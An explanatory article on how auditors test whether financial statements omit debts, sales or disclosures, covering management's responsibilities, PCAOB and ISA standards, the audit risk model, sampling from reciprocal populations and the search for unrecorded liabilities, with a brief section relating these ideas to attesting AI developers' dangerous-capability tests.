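# Who answers for what financial statements leave out: the auditor's completeness responsibility, its limits, and what could apply to AI evaluation

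## What completeness means in an audit

In auditing, completeness is the claim that a company's accounts include everything that belongs in them, including all debts, sales, expenses and the explanatory notes that accounting rules require. The company's managers make this claim when they present the accounts, and an outside auditor tests it. The claim is hard to test because an auditor who reads the accounts sees only what someone has included.

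### Who prepares accounts, who audits them and who relies on them

Financial statements are the formal accounts that a company issues, usually once a year. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single date; the difference is the owners' equity. The income statement subtracts the year's expenses from its revenue to give a profit or a loss. The cash flow statement records cash received and paid out, and notes explain matters that figures cannot convey, such as a lawsuit in progress or the terms of a loan. These notes, which accountants call disclosures, are part of the financial statements under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish audit regulator's edition of an international standard. A company can therefore leave something out of its accounts by omitting it from the notes, even if every number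 on the balance sheet is right.

Management prepares the statements and the board of directors supervises, but Irish law makes the directors themselves responsible for preparing them. An independent accounting firm then audits the statements and gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules in all important respects. According to IAASA, the purpose is to raise the confidence of shareholders, banks, suppliers who sell on credit and others who use the accounts but have no access to the company's books. The opinion does not cover whether the company will survive or whether its managers run it well. The audit also does not relieve management of any responsibility, and the division of duties for omissions depends on this.

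Much of this arrangement grew out of scandals. *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites the accounting firm PwC as saying that the stock market crash of 1929 led to the first requirements for American public companies to publish audited reports, and that the collapse of Enron and other companies in the early 2000s led to heavier duties for management. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards for public companies, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A separate private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that determine what American companies must report. Many other countries adopt the International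 Standards on Auditing, often with local additions, as Ireland does.

### Assertions, and a December electricity bill

Suppose a balance sheet shows €300,000 owed to suppliers. The managers who present it are claiming that the debts are real, that the company and nobody else owes them, that €300,000 is the right amount, and that the company owes its suppliers nothing more. Auditors call each of these claims an assertion.

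Most assertions in financial statements are implicit. By presenting the accounts as fair, for example, management implies that no debts have been left out. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 315* (2023) defines assertions as representations by management, "explicit or otherwise", about what the statements recognise, measure, present and disclose. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the guidance to the Australian version of the same standard, distinguishes them from the written representations that managers sign for the auditor. Management asserts completeness by issuing the accounts, even if no one has yet signed a letter about it.

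The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, sorts assertions into five categories, all of which one small transaction can illustrate. A company whose financial year ends on 31 December uses electricity throughout December, and in mid-January the supplier sends a bill for €4,000.

| Assertion | What management claims | How an electricity bill could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
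| Existence or occurrence | Assets and liabilities exist on the date of the accounts, and recorded transactions took place | The ledger shows a bill for power that no supplier delivered |
| Completeness | The accounts include all the transactions and balances that should be in them | Nobody enters the December bill |
| Rights and obligations | The company holds the rights to its assets and owes its liabilities | The bill is for a director's house |
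| Valuation or allocation | Amounts are appropriate | A clerk types €400 instead of €4,000 |
| Presentation and disclosure | Items carry the right labels and explanations | A clerk files the bill under long-term loans |

The international standards use more detailed categories, with one list for transactions and another for year-end balances. PCAOB lets auditors use other categories if these are good enough to identify the ways the accounts could be wrong. IAASA's definition of completeness covers disclosures as well as amounts, whereas the American definition covers transactions and accounts and puts disclosures in a separate category. If a company has not disclosed a lawsuit, an Irish auditor would therefore classify the omission under completeness and an American one would probably classify it under presentation and disclosure, but both would treat it as an error in the accounts.

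An existence error is an entry with nothing real behind it, while a completeness error is a real debt with no entry, such as a December electricity bill that was mislaid before anyone recorded it. If an auditor picks entries from the supplier ledger and checks the paperwork behind each one, every entry could pass and the December bill would still be missing, because the auditor can pick only from entries that somebody made. To find the bill, the auditor has to start from another record, such as the payments that left the bank in January.

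The missing electricity bill doesn't show up in the arithmetic of the accounts either. Suppose the company has assets of €500,000 and recorded liabilities of €300,000, which leaves equity of €200,000. With the €4,000 bill included, liabilities would be €304,000 and equity €196,000 (leaving tax aside). Liabilities and equity add up to €500,000 in both cases. Bookkeepers enter every transaction twice, here once as an expense and once as a debt, and a bookkeeper who forgets the bill leaves out both entries. The totals therefore still agree, even though the published profit is €4,000 too high.

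A bookkeeper might also enter the bill when it arrives in January, which puts it in the wrong year. The international list has a separate assertion, called cutoff, that transactions are recorded in the period in which they happened. The December balance sheet still omits a debt that existed on 31 December, so the effect on its reader is the same as if the bill had never been entered.

In the definition of completeness, the word "should" refers to what the company's accounting rules require. Suppose that in December the company also signed a contract to buy electricity for all of the following year. Even if the commitment is large, under ordinary accounting rules the company generally records no debt for power it has not yet received, so the balance sheet is complete without the contract. An auditor therefore needs to know the rules the company reports under to tell an omission from an item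 that was properly left out.

### Why managers under pressure understate debts

The lost electricity bill is most likely an honest mistake, and auditing standards cover mistakes as well as fraud. Deliberate errors, though, tend to misstate the accounts in one direction. IAASA gives the example of a company that plans to show its financial statements to lenders to raise working capital. Its auditor may judge that the accounts are more susceptible to fraud that overstates assets and revenue and understates liabilities and expenses, because such figures help secure the loan.

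Hiding a debt improves a company's ratio of liabilities to equity more than inventing an asset of the same size. Equity is assets minus liabilities, so both raise equity, but hiding a debt also lowers liabilities. A company with assets of €1,000,000 and liabilities of €600,000 has equity of €400,000 and a ratio of 1.5. If its managers invent €100,000 of stock in the warehouse, equity rises to €500,000 and the ratio falls to 1.2. If they instead hide €100,000 of unpaid expenses, equity also rises to €500,000, but liabilities fall to €500,000 and the ratio falls to 1.0. Loan contracts often cap ratios like this one, and a company that exceeds the cap may have to repay early, so managers close to the cap have a strong reason to lower the ratio. Invented stock also appears in the accounts, so an auditor can ask to see it in the warehouse, while a hidden debt leaves no entry to check.

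A small shop owner who wants to pay less tax has a reason to leave out cash sales, so the concern about completeness there is with revenue rather than debts. Auditors therefore do not give every assertion the same attention in every account. Under IAASA's definitions, an assertion about an account is "relevant" only if the auditor has identified a risk of material misstatement in that assertion. An auditor who sees no reason for debts to be left out could conclude that completeness is not a relevant assertion for them, and the audit then depends heavily on that early judgement.

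### The yardsticks: framework, materiality, assurance and criteria

A reporting framework is the set of rules that determines what should be in the accounts. The best known are US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles) and the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). IAASA defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and what the framework requires, so whether missing information counts as an omission depends on the framework. Under what auditors call a fair presentation framework, managers may have to disclose more than the rules specifically list if the accounts would otherwise give an unfair picture. A company can then follow every listed rule and still omit something it had to disclose.

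IAASA treats a misstatement or omission as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of the people who use the accounts, either alone or together with others. An auditor weighs its nature as well as its size. A missing €4,000 would not change a bank's mind about a company with sales of €50 million, but if the company lost every bill that arrived in January, the total might. The auditor is not responsible for finding errors that are immaterial to the statements as a whole. This limit is sensible but harder to apply to omissions than to entries, because an auditor can see how large a recorded item is but has to estimate how large a missing one could be before deciding whether to look for it.

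Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's report gives, and it comes in two levels. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which IAASA describes as high but not absolute, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion. Limited assurance rests on less work and leaves a greater risk of error. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, the practitioner reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. Companies commonly buy limited assurance on half-year figures. It gives little assurance about completeness in particular, because people rarely notice a missing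 item unless they look for it.

In an attestation, an independent party reports on a claim that someone else has made, judging it against stated criteria. In a financial audit, the reporting framework supplies those criteria. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants contrasts attestation with a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring as well as the reporting. A financial audit follows the attestation pattern because the company prepares the figures and the auditor reports on them. The institute's definition of misstatement expressly includes omissions, but an omission counts only if the criteria call for the missing information. If the criteria for a factory's safety report cover fire and machinery but not chemical storage, a report that doesn't mention chemicals contains no omission under this definition, even if the storeroom is dangerous.

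### The same question for AI developers

Some people want to apply this arrangement to artificial intelligence. NTIA called financial assurance "an obvious referent" for AI and drew from public comments a proposal that public AI companies assess their own controls over AI risk every year and have auditors attest to the assessment. Suppose a developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities and an outside party attests that the results are accurate. Every reported result could pass the check while some other danger went untested. Accounting rules require a company to include December's electricity in December's accounts even if the company forgets the bill. No comparable rules list every risk that an AI developer must test for, and someone still has to answer for the risks nobody tested, whether that is the developer, the outside party, or whoever wrote the criteria.

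## What the standards require of management and of the auditor

Under auditing standards, management is responsible for the completeness of the accounts, and the auditor may not rely on management's word alone. The PCAOB's American standards have numbers beginning with AS, while the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The two sets require much the same work but differ in a few places that matter for omissions.

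### What management takes on

Under ISA 210, the standard on the terms of an engagement, an auditor must get management to acknowledge its duties before accepting a client. Management must prepare the accounts under the reporting framework and run whatever internal control it considers necessary to keep out material misstatements. It must also give the auditor all the information that bears on the accounts, any further information the auditor asks for, and free access to staff. If management won't accept these terms, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires the audit.

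Internal control here means the company's own routines for getting its records right. To avoid missing the December electricity bill, a company might keep a list of suppliers that bill every month and have a clerk check each month that every supplier on it has sent a bill. Management is responsible for designing that check, and an auditor may test whether it works but does not run it.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify personally in each annual and quarterly report that, as far as they know, the report omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading.

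Near the end of the audit, management also signs a letter of written representations. Under ISA 580, the letter confirms that management has met its responsibility for the accounts, has given the auditor all relevant information and access, and has recorded all transactions and reflected them in the statements. The American standard, the PCAOB's AS 2805, has a similar list that includes the availability of all financial records, the completeness of the minutes of shareholder and board meetings, and the absence of unrecorded transactions. Management also represents that it has not kept any side agreements, written or oral, from the auditor. A side agreement might be a promise to take goods back from a customer, which would leave no entry in the ledger. The PCAOB's *AI 28*, an interpretation on evidence about income taxes, notes that no materiality limit applies to the statement about records,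 so managers cannot limit it to important ones.

The letter has some value, since a manager who has to sign that nothing is missing may check first, and can't later claim that nobody asked. But it is weak evidence of completeness, because a chief financial officer who doesn't know about the lost electricity bill will sign in good faith, and one who has hidden a loan will probably sign too.

### The 1986 interpretation on completeness

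American auditors once had a short rule on this weakness, *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, which the accounting profession's own rule-writers issued in April 1986 and the PCAOB later inherited. Under it, management's written representations were not enough evidence that nothing was missing, even when combined with the auditor's assessment of the company's controls.

The interpretation treats completeness separately because only completeness concerns items missing from the statements. The auditor first considered the inherent risk of omission, meaning how prone an account is to missing items before any controls are applied. If there could be omissions that might be material when added to errors elsewhere, the auditor had to perform substantive tests, which check the amounts themselves rather than the company's routines. The interpretation names two kinds of test.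 Analytical procedures compare figures that ought to move together, and tests of details of "related populations" look for traces of missing items in other records.

The amount of testing needed could vary with the quality of the controls. The interpretation stated that good controls may be an effective source of evidence about completeness. It also stated that auditors of businesses that take most of their revenue in cash, such as casinos and some charities, may find it difficult to keep the risk acceptably low without relying on controls.

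The audit risk model shows why. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010), audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. It depends on three things:

- inherent risk, the chance of a material misstatement before controls;
- control risk, the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it;
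- detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it.

The rule calls audit risk a "function" of these and asks for no figures, but textbooks commonly multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor wants audit risk no higher than 5%. For ordinary supplier debts, the auditor might put inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, which multiply to 40%. Detection risk can then be as high as 12.5%, because 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05. Reasonable substantive tests could keep it to that level.

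At a casino, inherent risk might be close to 100%. Customers get no receipts, and if an employee pockets cash before anyone counts it, there may be no second record to compare. Suppose the best available tests would still miss half of such thefts, so detection risk is 50%. If the auditor doesn't rely on controls, control risk is 100% and audit risk is 50%. To reduce audit risk to 5%, the auditor needs control risk of 10%, which only evidence from testing the controls can support. The auditor might check that two people always open and count each cash box together. These percentages are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any business where the only record of a sale is the one the company chose to make.

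The PCAOB deleted the completeness interpretation for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010. Eight new standards on risk took effect from the same date, and the SEC approved them in its *Order Approving Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010). One of them, now AS 1105 on audit evidence, replaced the standard that the interpretation belonged to, and risk assessment moved to what is now AS 2110. According to the SEC notice, most of the old rules on risk dated from the 1980s and described the auditor's duties in general terms, and the PCAOB wanted to update them to reflect changes in how firms worked and what it had found through its own oversight.

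The main points of the 1986 guidance survive elsewhere. Auditors still obtain representations from management "to complement other auditing procedures", in an older PCAOB wording. AS 2301, on responding to risks, requires the auditor to perform substantive procedures for every relevant assertion of every significant account, whatever the state of the controls. It also requires tests of controls where substantive procedures alone can't supply enough evidence, as with the casino.

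The standards no longer treat completeness separately. The auditor now addresses it through a general risk assessment that covers every assertion. This probably makes little practical difference, because the 1986 duty also depended on the auditor first deciding that material omissions could exist.

### AS 2110, from the business down to the assertion

The audit therefore depends on how the auditor decides what could be missing. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* governs that decision in American audits. It states most of its duties with the word "should", which under PCAOB rules means the auditor must comply unless they can show that another procedure met the same objective.

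Auditors begin by learning about the company's industry, structure, accounting policies, strategy and the measures others use to judge its performance. Some of this bears directly on unrecorded debts. Auditors should understand how the company finances itself, including its dependence on supplier financing. They should also know about its joint ventures and its variable interest entities (businesses a company may have to include in its accounts even without holding most of the votes), because they can hardly ask what an entity owes if they don't know it exists.

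Under paragraph .12, the auditor should "develop expectations about the disclosures that are necessary" for a fair presentation, in order to find risks of omitted or incomplete disclosures in the notes to the accounts. For example, a company might have a loan with strict conditions, a lawsuit from a former distributor and a director who rents it a warehouse. From these facts and the accounting rules, an auditor can list the notes to expect before seeing management's draft. If the draft doesn't mention the warehouse, the auditor can then see the omission, whereas the draft would have looked complete if read on its own.

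This is the closest American standards come to a direct method for finding omitted disclosures, but it depends on what the auditor knows. An auditor who has never heard of a lawsuit cannot expect to see it disclosed. The rest of the risk assessment is meant to supply that knowledge.

Analytical procedures are one source of evidence. The auditor uses an understanding of the business to predict how figures should relate, then compares the prediction with the books. If a company pays about 5% on its borrowings and reports €500,000 of interest for the year, it should owe around €10 million. If the balance sheet shows only €6 million of loans, the auditor needs an explanation. The company may have repaid €4 million in December, or it may have a loan that isn't in the accounts.

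The senior members of the audit team must also discuss how the accounts could be materially wrong. When they discuss fraud, they must set aside any belief that management is honest. They have to consider how someone could commit or conceal fraud by leaving out disclosures or by using transactions with related parties (people or businesses with close ties to the company). The auditor then questions management, the audit committee, the internal auditors and others who may have relevant information, such as in-house lawyers and employees who process unusual transactions. When weighing management's answers, the auditor must bear in mind that managers are often best placed to commit fraud.

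The auditor uses this information to identify risks, first for the statements as a whole and then for particular accounts, disclosures and assertions. The PCAOB suggests asking "what could go wrong?" within each significant account. For money owed to suppliers, a bill might arrive after the books close, or only one manager might deal with a particular supplier. The auditor estimates how likely each error is and how large it could be, before considering the company's controls, and decides which assertions are relevant.

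Size is one factor in deciding whether an account is significant. This seems like a poor test for omissions, because the more debt a company leaves out, the smaller the account becomes. The definition of a significant account partly addresses this problem. The auditor must consider understatement as well as overstatement, and the possibility of large contingent liabilities (debts that depend on a future event, such as losing a lawsuit) is a separate factor. A small balance is therefore no reason to skip an account, but the auditor has to remember this when the balance looks harmless.

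The auditor must treat every fraud risk as a significant risk, meaning one that needs special consideration. The auditor must also presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue, always include the risk that managers override controls among the fraud risks, and evaluate how someone could use missing disclosures to deceive. AS 2110 contains no matching presumption about unrecorded debts, so the auditor has to identify any such risk from the facts of the company.

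The auditor has to revise the risk assessment and change the planned tests if evidence contradicts the assessment at any point before the audit ends. The auditor also has to gather evidence beyond the risk assessment procedures, because those procedures alone never provide enough for an opinion.

### The spectrum of risk and the final check in the international standards

ISA 315 covers the same subject outside the United States. The Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020) reproduces the international text. It requires auditors to plan their work so that it does not favour evidence that supports management over evidence that contradicts it. If the auditor finds a risk that the company's own process should have identified but did not, the auditor must find out why. For example, if a company has guaranteed a sister company's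 bank loan and its finance team never considered the guarantee when preparing the accounts, the auditor has to deal with the guarantee and also ask what else the team missed.

According to the IAASB staff's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022), an assertion is relevant when it carries a risk of material misstatement, meaning a reasonable possibility both that a misstatement will occur and that it would be material. Auditors then assess inherent risk separately from control risk and place it on the "spectrum of inherent risk", which runs from lower to higher based on likelihood and magnitude together. Complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty and the temptation for managers to distort the figures all raise an item's inherent risk.

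The risk of an omission depends on both its likelihood and its magnitude. A missing utility bill is fairly likely and very small, while an unrecorded guarantee may be unlikely but could exceed the company's equity. An auditor who looked only at likelihood would tend to spend time on the utility bills. According to the guide, a risk with low likelihood but very high magnitude can still be high on the spectrum, and auditors may treat it as significant, although significant risks will more often be high in both. The higher the risk, the more persuasive the evidence the auditor needs.

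Near the end of the risk assessment, the auditor performs a check that the IAASB calls a stand-back. The auditor returns to every material class of transactions, balance or disclosure for which they initially identified no risk of material misstatement, and considers whether that conclusion still holds. The board added this step to make the identification of risks more complete.

As a second safeguard, ISA 330, on responses to risk, requires the auditor to perform some substantive procedure on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, even where the risk assessment found no risk of material misstatement. The IAASB considered dropping this requirement when it introduced the stand-back, since both protect against imperfect risk assessment, but decided to keep it.

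Neither measure guarantees a test for missing items. In the same revision, the board clarified that the auditor need not test every assertion about a material balance and should concentrate on those where a misstatement could reasonably be material. An auditor who sees a material figure for trade debts, judges that the risk is false entries, and checks the invoices for a selection of them could satisfy ISA 330 without doing any work on unrecorded debts. The stand-back starts from items the auditor already knows to be material, so it is also of limited help in finding a debt that has no account and that nobody has mentioned. ISA 315 also explicitly does not require the auditor to search exhaustively for every possible source of evidence about risk.

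The American rule in AS 2301 applies to the relevant assertions of significant accounts, whereas the international rule in ISA 330 applies to everything material. ISA 330 therefore covers more accounts, but it gives the auditor more choice over which assertions to test in the additional ones. Under both rules, whether the auditor tests completeness depends on the auditor's judgement of whether something could be missing.

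### What is in force in December 2026

ISA 315 (Revised 2019) has applied to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2021. The IAASB began revising ISA 240, the fraud standard, in 2022 and published the new version in July 2025. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so auditors of companies with calendar financial years will use the older text for the 2026 accounts and the revised one for 2027. The revised standard requires auditors to look for fraud throughout the risk assessment and, for listed companies, to describe in the audit report the fraud-related matters that needed most attention. Management and those who oversee it still have the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud.

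In the United States, amendments to AS 1105 apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which includes calendar-year audits for 2026. The Federal Register (2024) announced that date subject to SEC approval, and the PCAOB lists the amended standard with it. In October 2025 the PCAOB staff issued examples of how to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives the auditor in electronic form. This matters for omissions because auditors often look for missing items in bank records, and a bank file that comes through the company could be missing some lines.

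Only two paragraphs of AS 2110 change on 15 December 2026, the overview of risk assessment and the passage on what the auditor learns when accepting or keeping a client. The duties about expected disclosures, fraud and omitted information do not change. AS 2401 on fraud and AS 2805 on representations continue in the versions that took effect for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

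### Where the auditor's duty stops

An audit gives reasonable assurance, but even a well-run one can miss a material omission, for reasons listed in the standards. Under ISA 200, auditors cannot be certain that they have complete information, even after carrying out procedures to check, because managers or others may fail to provide it, by accident or on purpose. Auditors also have no power to search premises or seize papers, and they are not experts in detecting forged documents.

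Someone who hides a debt usually tries to hide the traces too, so auditors are more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, according to both ISA 240 and AS 2401. Two forms of concealment are particularly hard to deal with.

Management override happens when managers bypass controls they run. Even if a company has a good routine for matching deliveries to invoices, the finance director can tell a clerk to keep one supplier's invoices in a drawer until February. The routine will still look flawless for every other supplier. Auditors have to treat this risk as present in every company, and under AS 2401 they respond by examining journal entries, reviewing past estimates for bias and asking about the purpose of significant unusual transactions. These procedures help most with manipulated entries. An unrecorded debt has no journal entry to examine, although payments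 on it might.

Collusion, in which two or more people cooperate to deceive, can defeat the many controls and audit procedures that rely on one person's record to check another's. For example, if a lender agrees with the finance director to confirm a balance of €2 million when the company owes €12 million, the auditor receives a letter that appears independent but supports a false figure.

A material omission that surfaces after the audit therefore doesn't by itself show that the auditor failed. ISA 200 says so explicitly, but it also warns that the limits of an audit do not excuse an auditor who settled for weak evidence. The auditor answers for the quality of the search and the conclusion drawn from it, while management answers for the missing debt. This division is fair when the auditor had sound reasons to consider the risk low. It is harder to defend when those reasons were mainly what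 management told the auditor, which is why the 1986 interpretation was so blunt about representations.

### When management refuses to sign or blocks the work

An auditor who cannot get the evidence faces a scope limitation and has to decide what kind of report is still possible. An unqualified opinion is the clean one that companies want. In a qualified opinion the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated matter. In a disclaimer the auditor gives no opinion at all. (There is also an adverse opinion, for accounts that the auditor has found to be wrong as a whole, and that requires evidence rather than a lack of it.)

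Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805*, an auditor cannot give an unqualified opinion if management refuses to provide written representations. The auditor ordinarily disclaims an opinion or resigns, but may decide that a qualified opinion is appropriate, depending on what management refused to confirm and why. The auditor should also consider whether to keep relying on management's other representations. For example, if a finance director will confirm everything except that there are no side agreements, the auditor has reason to re-examine the answers already on file.

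ISA 580 gives the auditor less discretion. If management won't confirm that it has met its responsibility for the accounts, or that it has handed over all information and recorded all transactions, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. The auditor must also disclaim if it doubts management's integrity so much that those confirmations are unreliable. If management refuses to confirm other matters, the auditor reassesses management's integrity and decides what to do.

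Restrictions on the audit itself have similar consequences. Under the PCAOB's AS 3105, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. Under international standards, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction and, if it refuses, generally raises the matter with the board. If the auditor then can't obtain the evidence another way, it gives a qualified opinion when the possible effects on the financial statements are material but confined. If the effects could be both material and pervasive, the auditor resigns where that is possible and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Under ISA 210, the auditor generally may not accept an engagement if management proposes restrictions in advance that would lead to a disclaimer.

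These penalties work well against open refusal. A company that needs audited accounts for its lenders has a strong reason to avoid a disclaimer, so it will usually let the auditor see the file. The penalties do much less about a manager who signs a false letter or never mentions the bank account that holds the hidden loan. An auditor who doesn't know that a record exists won't notice that access to it has been restricted.

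### Which party answers for which omission

The table below summarizes these duties for four kinds of omission. The rule-maker is whoever writes the reporting framework, such as the Financial Accounting Standards Board in the United States. The board of directors is listed separately from management because the standards require it to oversee the accounts and the controls, often through an audit committee. One party's responsibility does not reduce another's. If an auditor misses a concealed debt that it should have found, the auditor has failed, but the managers who concealed the debt remain just as responsible.

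| Omission | Management | Board | Auditor | Rule-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error, such as a lost electricity bill | Keeps records and runs controls that would catch it; corrects it | Oversees the controls | Tests for missing items where a material omission is reasonably possible; does not answer for immaterial ones | No part, since the rule already requires the item |
| Misjudged rule, such as a lawsuit that managers wrongly think needs no note | Interprets and applies the framework correctly | Questions difficult judgements | Forms an independent expectation of the necessary disclosures and challenges the gap | Clarifies the rule if its wording caused the mistake |
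| Concealed debt | Answers first, for the omission and for any false representation | Oversees management, follows up tips, and tells the auditor of any suspicion | Plans for fraud and override and seeks reasonable assurance; may miss the debt despite a proper audit | No part in the concealment, since the rule already requires the item |
| Item the rules do not require, such as an ordinary contract to buy next year's electricity | Reports it only if a fair picture needs it; may choose to disclose it anyway | May ask for voluntary disclosure | Checks that the framework really permits leaving it out; has no misstatement to report if it does | Answers for where the line falls |

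## Why omissions need their own tests, and how the search for unrecorded liabilities works

An auditor can't find the lost electricity bill by picking entries from the ledger. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, requires an auditor looking for omitted items to sample from a source that includes them.

### Why a larger sample of the ledger doesn't help

Suppose a company receives 1,000 bills in a year, and its clerk enters 900 and loses 100. An auditor who checks 60 of the 900 entries against the original bills will find none of the lost ones, nor would checking all 900 reveal them. If the auditor instead gets a list of all 1,000 bills from the suppliers, picks 60 at random and looks for each in the ledger, the chance of picking none of the lost bills is less than 1 in 500.

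The PCAOB standard separates two ways a test can mislead. Sampling risk is the chance that the items picked differ from the rest, and it falls as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including the choice of the wrong procedure. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor writes to customers to confirm the company's recorded receivables (the amounts they owe it). The replies cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables, and writing to more of the same customers doesn't change that. Under the standard, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. This seems optimistic for omissions, because the auditor has to plan a test for unrecorded debts without knowing whom the company owes.

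The rule appears in the same words in the PCAOB's *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling*, the standard's number until the end of 2016. That section has applied since 1983. An amendment taking effect on 15 December 2026 changes the paragraph with the receivables example but not the paragraph on choosing the right source.

Auditors use the term "reciprocal population" for a separate set of records in which a missing item would appear. The PCAOB gives two examples. An auditor can look for unrecorded purchases by sampling the payments a company makes after year-end, because the company usually still has to pay a bill it forgot to record. An auditor can look for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents, because the warehouse fills one in for each delivery whether or not the accounts department bills the customer.

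Shipping documents are useful here because people outside billing produce them for a different purpose. If one person both ships the goods and sends the bills, they can leave a sale out of both records, and the documents give the auditor much less evidence. A casino may have no separate set of records in which an omitted item would appear.

### What the sampling arithmetic assumes

An appendix to the PCAOB sampling standard contains a more detailed version of the audit risk model. It splits detection risk into two parts, the risk that analytical procedures miss a misstatement and the risk that tests of details miss it:

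audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical procedures risk × test of details risk

Suppose an auditor wants audit risk of 5% for unrecorded supplier debts, puts inherent risk at 100% and expects the company's controls to catch a material omission about half the time. If the auditor does no analytical work, that factor is 100% and drops out:

5% = 100% × 50% × 10%

The tests of details can therefore have a 10% chance of missing a material omission. If analytical procedures would miss the omission only 30% of the time, the tests' chance of missing it can rise to 33%, and the auditor can use a smaller sample.

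According to the appendix, some auditors find the model useful for planning, but it does not include every factor. A footnote adds that the model assumes nonsampling risk is negligible. That assumption fails when an auditor tests for omissions by picking items from the ledger. The auditor may plan for a 10% risk, but the test will miss every omission, so its real risk is 100%. Audit risk is then 100% × 50% × 100% = 50%, even though the auditor's working papers show 5%.

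The same problem arises with a clean sample. In another example from the standard, an auditor checks 60 items for evidence that a control operated, finds no failures, and may conclude that the failure rate in the whole population is probably no higher than 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of picking 60 items without a failure would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An auditor willing to accept a 10% risk would need only 45 clean items. Two failures in the 60 would not support the same conclusion, even though 2 out of 60 is only 3.3%, because a population with a 5% failure rate would produce two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

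This arithmetic works for missing bills too, but only if the auditor samples from a population that could contain them. If sixty bills picked from a complete list of suppliers' bills all appear in the ledger, that suggests the company has failed to record at most about 5% of its bills. Finding no errors in sixty ledger entries suggests only that at most about 5% of the entries are wrong, and the share of missing bills could still be 0% or 50%.

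### Estimating what two sources both missed

An auditor with two reciprocal populations can estimate how many omissions were not found through either one. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The PCAOB standard does not include this calculation, and the figures here are only an illustration.

Suppose an auditor finds 40 unrecorded bills by going through later payments and 30 by going through suppliers' statements, and 24 bills are on both lists. The auditor then knows of 46 bills (40 + 30 − 24). The statements contained 24 of the 40 bills on the payments list, or 60%. If they also contained 60% of all the unrecorded bills, their 30 bills imply a total of about 50:

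40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

About 4 bills therefore remain unseen.

The estimate is reliable only if the two sources are independent, meaning that a bill in one is no more or less likely to appear in the other. This is doubtful for payments and statements. A supplier that sends regular statements is also likely to press for prompt payment, so its bills tend to appear in both sources, while bills from less organised suppliers tend to appear in neither. Suppose there were another 30 unrecorded bills from suppliers who send no statements and have not yet been paid. The auditor's two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 50 when the true total was 80.

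The method also estimates the number of bills, not their value. The four unseen bills might be worth a few thousand euros, or one of them might be larger than the other 49 bills combined. The overlap is still worth checking, because if the two lists had shared only 5 bills, the estimate would be 240 bills, and the auditor would have good reason to think that most of the omissions had not been found.

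### The search, one record at a time

Auditors usually look for missing debts with a procedure called the search for unrecorded liabilities. *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a McGraw Hill textbook chapter, starts the search with a question to management about how the company finds unrecorded bills when it closes its books. The answer affects how much work the auditor does next. If a company records bills only when it pays them, every bill unpaid on 31 December will be missing unless someone adds it by hand.

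The auditor takes the payments a company made in the weeks after a 31 December year-end, picks all the large ones and perhaps a sample of the rest, and reads the invoice and delivery record behind each. If the company received the goods or services by 31 December, the auditor checks that the debt is in the year-end accounts. For example, if the company paid for December's electricity in January and the year-end accounts show no debt for it, the debt was omitted. This test can find a bill that nobody recorded until the company paid it, but not one that is still unpaid when the auditor finishes or that was paid from a bank account the auditor doesn't know about.

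**Payables entered after year-end.** The auditor also checks the purchases the company recorded in January and February for deliveries that took place in December. This finds bills the company entered late and has not yet paid, which matters most when the company is short of cash and pays its suppliers slowly. This check misses bills that nobody has entered.

**Invoices held but not entered.** Most companies have some invoices waiting for approval. The auditor asks for the file and looks for invoices dated before year-end. These may be in neither the payments nor the purchases journal, so the file can show debts that the first two tests miss. But the company decides what goes in the file, so the auditor will not find bills there that a clerk keeps in a drawer or that a supplier has not sent yet.

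When a delivery arrives, someone in the warehouse usually signs a receiving report. The auditor looks for reports from before year-end that have no matching invoice, and can estimate what the company owes from the price on the purchase order. This finds a 29 December delivery even if the supplier doesn't send a bill until March. It works badly for services, because nobody signs a receiving report for electricity, legal advice or a consultant's time.

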